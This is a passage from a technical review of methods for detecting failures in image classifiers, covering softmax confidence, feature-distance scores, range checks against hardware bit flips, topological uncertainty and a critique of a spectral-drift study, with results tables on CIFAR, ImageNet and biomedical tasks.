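Jaeger and colleagues also found that low numerical precision can damage the confidence ranking. In 16-bit arithmetic, a class that leads by 9 in score and a class that leads by 30 both get a confidence of exactly 100%. Using 16 bits lowered a convolutional network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.937 to 0.920. In a vision transformer, whose scores were more extreme, even the usual 32 bits lowered it from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues recommend calculating softmax in 64 bits.

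Bungert and colleagues repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on four biomedical tasks. They tested each network on corrupted images and also on images from other clinics or experimental batches, or on variants of a disease that were missing from its training data. The table gives the AURC of plain softmax.

| Task | Clean | Corrupted | Other clinics or batches | New disease variants |
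|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | – | 12.1% |

The new skin lesions were keratoses, some benign and some malignant. An AURC of 49% on this two-class task means that accepted predictions were wrong about half the time, averaged over all levels of coverage. Restricting the network to its most confident answers would have helped little.

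Again, no alternative was reliably better than softmax, although dropout averaging lowered the AURC slightly in most conditions. Average scores also hid reversals between conditions. Dropout averaging made failure detection worse on darkened chest X-rays but better on brightened ones, and DeVries and Taylor's method was the best at one skin clinic but did poorly at another. A monitor that passes a test under one disturbance may therefore fail under a closely related one. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of these systems is reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

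### Adding information from the last hidden layer

Softmax confidence reflects little of what happens in the last hidden layer. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a small change in the layer's features affects the confidence only if the change has a component along a single direction, the gradient of the confidence. A change perpendicular to that gradient may be harmless, but it can reveal that an image is unusual.

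Their method, CANARY, uses that information in four steps:

1. Find the directions along which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them. Shin and Kim argue that softmax confidence already reflects these.
2. Measure how far what remains of a new image's features lies from its hundredth-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
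4. Combine the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on clean images.

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with softmax and 18 other scores on ImageNet networks, three of them convolutional. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the convolutional networks over 75 combinations of corruption and severity and two sets of unusual photographs. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together.

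| Score | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the full feature space | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The distances alone performed worse than softmax, and CANARY improved on softmax by less than one percentage point. Its main advantage is consistency. Across five networks, its AUROC matched or beat that of softmax in 379 of 385 comparisons and was never more than 0.0002 lower.

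The distance added the least information in the convolutional networks that Shin and Kim tested on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on its own was only 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 for vision transformer features. The combined score improved on softmax by 0.004 in one network and 0.001 in the other.

Combining error-detection signals carelessly can make detection worse. Gogulapati measured the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. He then fitted a logistic regression to combine this distance with softmax confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly softmax spreads its probability. The table gives the number of errors among the accepted test images.

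| Predictions accepted | Softmax | Distance | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 | 286 |

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.923 for softmax alone, even though it included softmax. Gogulapati suggests that most confident predictions have nearly identical softmax values, so adding a noisy distance changes their ranking. Logistic regression is also fitted to give accurate error probabilities rather than a good ranking. CANARY instead uses the weight that gives the highest AUROC on clean images. On the CIFAR-100 networks, 90% to 95% of the weight went to softmax. Gogulapati tested only one network, on clean images and with a simple distance, so a better distance might still help under stress.

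### Range checks for hardware faults

Internal monitors have a clearer advantage when a hardware fault produces an abnormally large activation. Li, Hari and colleagues injected faults into AlexNet and found that most of the wrong values that changed its prediction were outside the layer's normal range.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes Ranger, a method that corrects faults by keeping activations within their normal range. Ranger runs the fault-free network on sample images to derive limits for the activations, then adds a step after selected layers that enforces them. If the normal maximum is 20 and a flipped bit turns 0.5 into $10^{38}$, Ranger brings the value back into the normal range. The value is still wrong, but the error is now small enough for later layers to absorb.

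The activation function is a natural place for the limits because it occurs throughout most networks. Ranger also limits values in other layers, since a fault between two activation functions can spread before the next limit applies. Limits cannot correct a wrong value within the normal range, such as a change from 0.5 to 15. Ranger corrects the values it catches, so it works as an alarm only if the program also reports each change.

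Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, built a detector that also looks for faults a range check would miss. They tested it on a ResNet-20 with 32-bit weights, trained on CIFAR-10, by introducing 4,160 permanent faults, each a flipped bit in a random weight. The first stage adds up each convolutional layer's outputs and raises an alarm if the sum is more than six standard deviations above its normal average. The threshold comes from the layer with the highest average sum.

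This check caught 98.5% of the wrong predictions that the faults caused but only 17% of the 645 faults that could cause one. The two figures differ so much because a flip in the highest exponent bit causes wrong predictions for many images, while most other harmful faults affect only a few. On average, a fault that the check caught led to roughly 300 times as many wrong predictions as one that it missed. The hard-to-detect faults caused 1.4% of the wrong predictions but make up most of the 645 faults, although Turco and colleagues describe them as 1.4% of critical faults.

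The second stage starts when the margin is small, which happens for about 5.5% of images. The system then runs stored test images and raises an alarm if any prediction differs from the fault-free result. Turco and colleagues chose the test images by repeatedly adding the one that exposed the most faults not yet covered.

| Test images | Wrong predictions caught | Harmful faults caught | Extra computation |
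|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 17% | Sums only |
| 1 | 99.1% | 51% | About 6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 87% | About 28% |
| 21 | 99.7% | 92.5% | About 116% |

The last column is the number of test images multiplied by 5.5%. Turco and colleagues call the overhead moderate, but using 21 test images would more than double the average computation, and five achieve most of the benefit.

The test images reveal permanent faults because their correct answers are known and the fault is still present when the network processes them. They would not reveal a temporary bit flip that has already disappeared, or an error caused by a blurred photograph on working hardware. The first stage also depends on number formats in which changing a single bit can produce an enormous value, so its success with 32-bit weights may not carry over to 8-bit networks.

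### Activation patterns and unusual inputs

Lacombe and colleagues designed topological uncertainty to detect inputs that activate a network in an unusual way, even when every activation is within its normal range. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the method connects neuron $i$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next with strength $|W_{ij}x_i|$, where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight between them. It then finds the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of connections with the greatest total strength that links all the neurons without forming a loop, and sorts the strengths of those connections.

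If $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the sorted strengths for a new image and $\bar{w}_1,\dots,\bar{w}_N$ are the averages for training images with the same predicted class, the distance for that pair of layers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-\bar{w}_i)^2}$$

The topological uncertainty is the average of these distances over the network. For example, strengths of 5, 3 and 1 compared with averages of 4, 3 and 2 give a distance of 0.82. Sorting the strengths removes the information about which neurons each connection joins, so two images that activate different neurons equally strongly can produce the same sorted list.

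In the experiment with inverted pixels, topological uncertainty rose as accuracy fell, while confidence hardly changed. Lacombe and colleagues suggest tracking the distribution of topological uncertainty over batches of new images, such as each day's data, because a sudden shift would indicate that the inputs have changed.

The score was also tested on separating CIFAR-10 images from images of other kinds. In the table, AUROC is the probability that, given one CIFAR-10 image and one other image, the score correctly identifies the one that is not from CIFAR-10.

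| Foreign images | Confidence | Topological uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.583 | 0.947 |
| Clothing | 0.549 | 0.864 |
| House numbers | 0.276 | 0.658 |
| Textures | 0.326 | 0.573 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 0.882 |

The confidence baseline is unusually poor. An AUROC below 0.5 means the network was generally more confident on foreign images than on familiar ones. For house numbers, treating high confidence as the warning sign would have given an AUROC of 0.724, better than topological uncertainty. Nobody could know in advance to reverse the score, but the comparison shows how much topological uncertainty's apparent advantage over confidence depends on this particular network.

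Detecting unusual images is also a different task from detecting errors. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a line. Suppose the features of cats cluster around −2 and those of dogs around 2. A failure detector should reject an image at 0 because it is ambiguous. An image at 10 is unlike any dog in the training data but even less like a cat, so softmax gives it high confidence, and only a detector of unusual inputs would reject it. Scores designed to find unusual images can therefore be worse at finding ordinary mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, softmax had an AUROC of 0.901 for detecting errors. Of two popular scores for unusual inputs, energy (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores) had 0.847 and ODIN (softmax with rescaled scores and a slightly altered input) had 0.795.

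### Markers for whole networks

Other internal measurements assess a network before it goes into use. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents measures of how the features of each class are arranged in the last hidden layer. Among the most useful was the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the features of one class spread.

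Researchers trained several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with different training settings, then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its features to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. Within each of five architectures, the probe's accuracy correlated with the effective dimension on CIFAR-10 at 0.68 to 0.95, but with accuracy on CIFAR-10 at only 0.12 to 0.76. Networks that had compressed each class into fewer directions transferred less well.

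Chou and colleagues then examined 20 published ImageNet architectures, including some transformers, each with an older and a newer set of weights. In one pair, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2, and probe accuracy on flower species fell from 88% to 79%. Across nine datasets, the geometric markers predicted the better set of weights 73.0% of the time, while choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37.2% of the time. Since the newer weights always had the higher ImageNet accuracy, always choosing the older ones would have been right about 63% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than the markers.

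These markers may help researchers choose which network to adapt to a new task. They do not identify which individual predictions are wrong, and the experiments involved new classes, not increasing noise or hardware damage.

### The spectral-drift study

The strongest recent claim that internal layers reveal errors invisible to confidence comes from Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*. Spectral drift is the difference between the frequency patterns of successive layers' activations:

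$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal{F}(A_k)-\mathcal{F}(A_{k+1})\rVert_2$$

Here $A_k$ is the set of activations at the $k$-th measuring point, and $\mathcal{F}$ is a short-time Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies section by section. Arunan's hypothesis is that errors disturb the smooth progression from layer to layer, and that later processing keeps this disturbance from showing in the output.

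In a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, drift averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for right ones, a difference of 1.9%. The difference was statistically significant, but with 10,000 images even a tiny difference can be significant. The standard deviations were about 1, so the two groups overlap almost completely. Arunan reports a standardised difference of 0.16, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 if drift is normally distributed. A randomly chosen wrong prediction would then have higher drift than a randomly chosen right one about 55% of the time.

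The detector uses much more than drift. It takes frequency features, wavelet features (which describe patterns at several scales) and simple statistics from five points in the network, and a small recurrent network learns to predict errors from them. With three random seeds, its AUROC was 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, giving a mean of 0.790 and a standard deviation of 0.253. Three runs this far apart cannot show that the method beats chance on average.

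Removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC for the first seed from 0.909 to 0.958, though Arunan cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. Still, the result is not evidence that the detector's success depends on spectral drift.

The comparison with confidence has a more serious problem. Arunan reports that softmax and the other output-based scores were hardly better than chance. Other studies of convolutional networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 found far higher values:

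| Study | Network's accuracy | Softmax | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arunan | 94% | 0.505 | 0.529 | 0.557 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.3% | 0.901 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 94.4% | 0.937 | – | – |
| Gogulapati | 92.9% | 0.923 | – | – |

A softmax AUROC of 0.505 would mean that the network was as confident in its errors as in its right answers. A mistake in the baseline measurements is a likelier explanation than Arunan's suggestion that natural errors are hard to detect, because the other three studies also tested natural errors. Compared with the published softmax values, the detector's average of 0.790 is worse, its first seed is about equal, and only its best seed is better.

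Even the best seed's score may not reflect performance on new images. According to Arunan, the same validation set was used to train the first stage on right and wrong predictions, to decide when to stop training based on AUROC, and to compute the final scores. A detector with 1.3 million parameters could memorise the few hundred errors such a set probably contains. The same method reached only 0.519 on a ResNet-18.

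The study is therefore evidence of a very slight average difference in drift in one network. It does not establish that internal frequencies reveal errors that confidence misses. That would require a detector using these frequencies to beat a correctly measured softmax score on images not used in its training, over many seeds.

### Which failures each monitor catches

No single score covers all kinds of failure, and hardware faults need separate checks. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in tests on a standard collection of benchmarks that using two scores, which together covered unusual inputs and ordinary mistakes, made classifiers substantially more reliable than using one.

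| Failure | Most suitable monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit produces an enormous activation | Range check or layer sum | Misses wrong values of normal size |
| A permanent fault changes only a few predictions | Test images with known answers | Adds computation and misses temporary faults |
| Noise or blur brings the top class scores close together | Softmax confidence | Misses errors with a large margin |
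| An image is unlike the training data but has a large margin | Feature distance or topological uncertainty | Also flags unusual images that the network gets right |
| A disturbed image has typical features of the wrong class | None of these | Looks like a correct prediction |

Range checks are poor at detecting image corruption because blur weakens activations instead of enlarging them, as Hossain and colleagues found. Similarity measures can't replace range checks because they compare a stressed run with a clean one, and in ordinary use there is no clean run.

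The last row of the table is the hardest case. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a disturbed image whose features are typical of the wrong class. The brightened skin lesion may be such a case, and Bungert and colleagues found other cases among undisturbed images, including a malignant lesion whose features lay deep among those of benign lesions. But many of the silent failures they plotted for images from one skin clinic lay near the border between the classes, where a better confidence score could have flagged them.

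Detecting errors that look ordinary at every layer requires evidence from outside the network, such as readings from a second sensor or a person's review of a random sample of accepted predictions. If 1% of accepted predictions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.
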